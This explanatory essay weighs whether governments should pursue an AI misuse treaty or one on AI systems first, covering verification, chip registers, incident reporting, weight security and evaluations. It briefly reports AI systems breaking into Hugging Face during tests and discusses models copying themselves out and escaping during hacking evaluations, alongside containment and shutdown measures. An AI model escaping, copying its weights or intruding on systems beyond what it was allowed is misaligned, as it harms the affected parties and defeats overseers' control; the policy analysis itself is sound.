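A misuse treaty could likewise reassure the public without addressing harmful behaviour by developers' own systems. A company could refuse every dangerous request from its customers, as a misuse treaty would require, and still have an accident like the Hugging Face break-in during its own tests. Ministers who had just spent two years on a treaty might also be reluctant to start another.

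Delay would probably hurt a treaty on AI systems more than one on misuse. Governments will probably be able to check criminal laws or place a test order for DNA in 2030 about as well as they can now, but limits on training will become harder to check as dangerous models need fewer chips. According to the Persuasion essay, monitoring could become impossible within a few years. If that is roughly right, governments that leave the AI systems treaty until last may be unable to verify it.

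The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in September that the United States and China should immediately discuss loss of control and the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought recent incidents had made the subject urgent and saw signs of an opportunity for talks. The Institute for Progress recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to draw up guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. Preparing to verify a limit should be easier to agree on than the limit itself, because it does not commit either country to accepting the limit.

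Insisting on the harder treaty first is also risky. Talks on a development limit could fail, or last as long as those on autonomous weapons, and in the meantime governments might neglect pathogen safeguards that they would readily have accepted. Governments need not delay misuse measures until a wider agreement is ready. The case for urgency is stronger for technical preparation, such as keeping a register of chips, because a government that has lost track of chips cannot easily catch up later.

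The choice of members also matters. Amodei's sequence starts with democracies, whereas the Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a body with wider legitimacy should have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems, and that arms control offers experience of verification between rivals. A small group could agree on tests sooner, but China would have less reason to adopt standards it had no part in writing.

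### Measures that serve both

Some measures would help whichever treaty came first, such as a duty to report serious incidents based on the damage they cause, whoever or whatever was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham said AI tools had enabled the November 2026 cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but that investigators had not established who was responsible. If one treaty covered attacks by people and another covered AI systems acting alone, Britain would not have known at first which to invoke.

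Better security for models also helps against both dangers. Strong controls on a model's weights make it harder for a criminal or a foreign spy to steal them and for the model to copy itself out. Stopping the model takes extra precautions, because it already operates inside the company's systems and may hold passwords that an outsider lacks. Governments could exchange general security practices, but they would find it harder to promise not to steal from each other. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists stronger protection against model theft among the measures Amodei wants to use to keep China from overtaking the United States.

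Evaluations are the third shared measure. A test of a model's hacking ability helps estimate both what a criminal could do with it and what it could do unprompted. Embedded evaluators could examine both risks, since they would see the model during training and its safeguards at release. Few governments can do this work alone. Britain has offered other countries its institute's help. The institute's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

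More testing would carry its own risks, since the worst incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations of hacking ability. An agreement to test more models would therefore need rules on isolating the test systems, monitoring them and shutting them down at the first sign of an escape.
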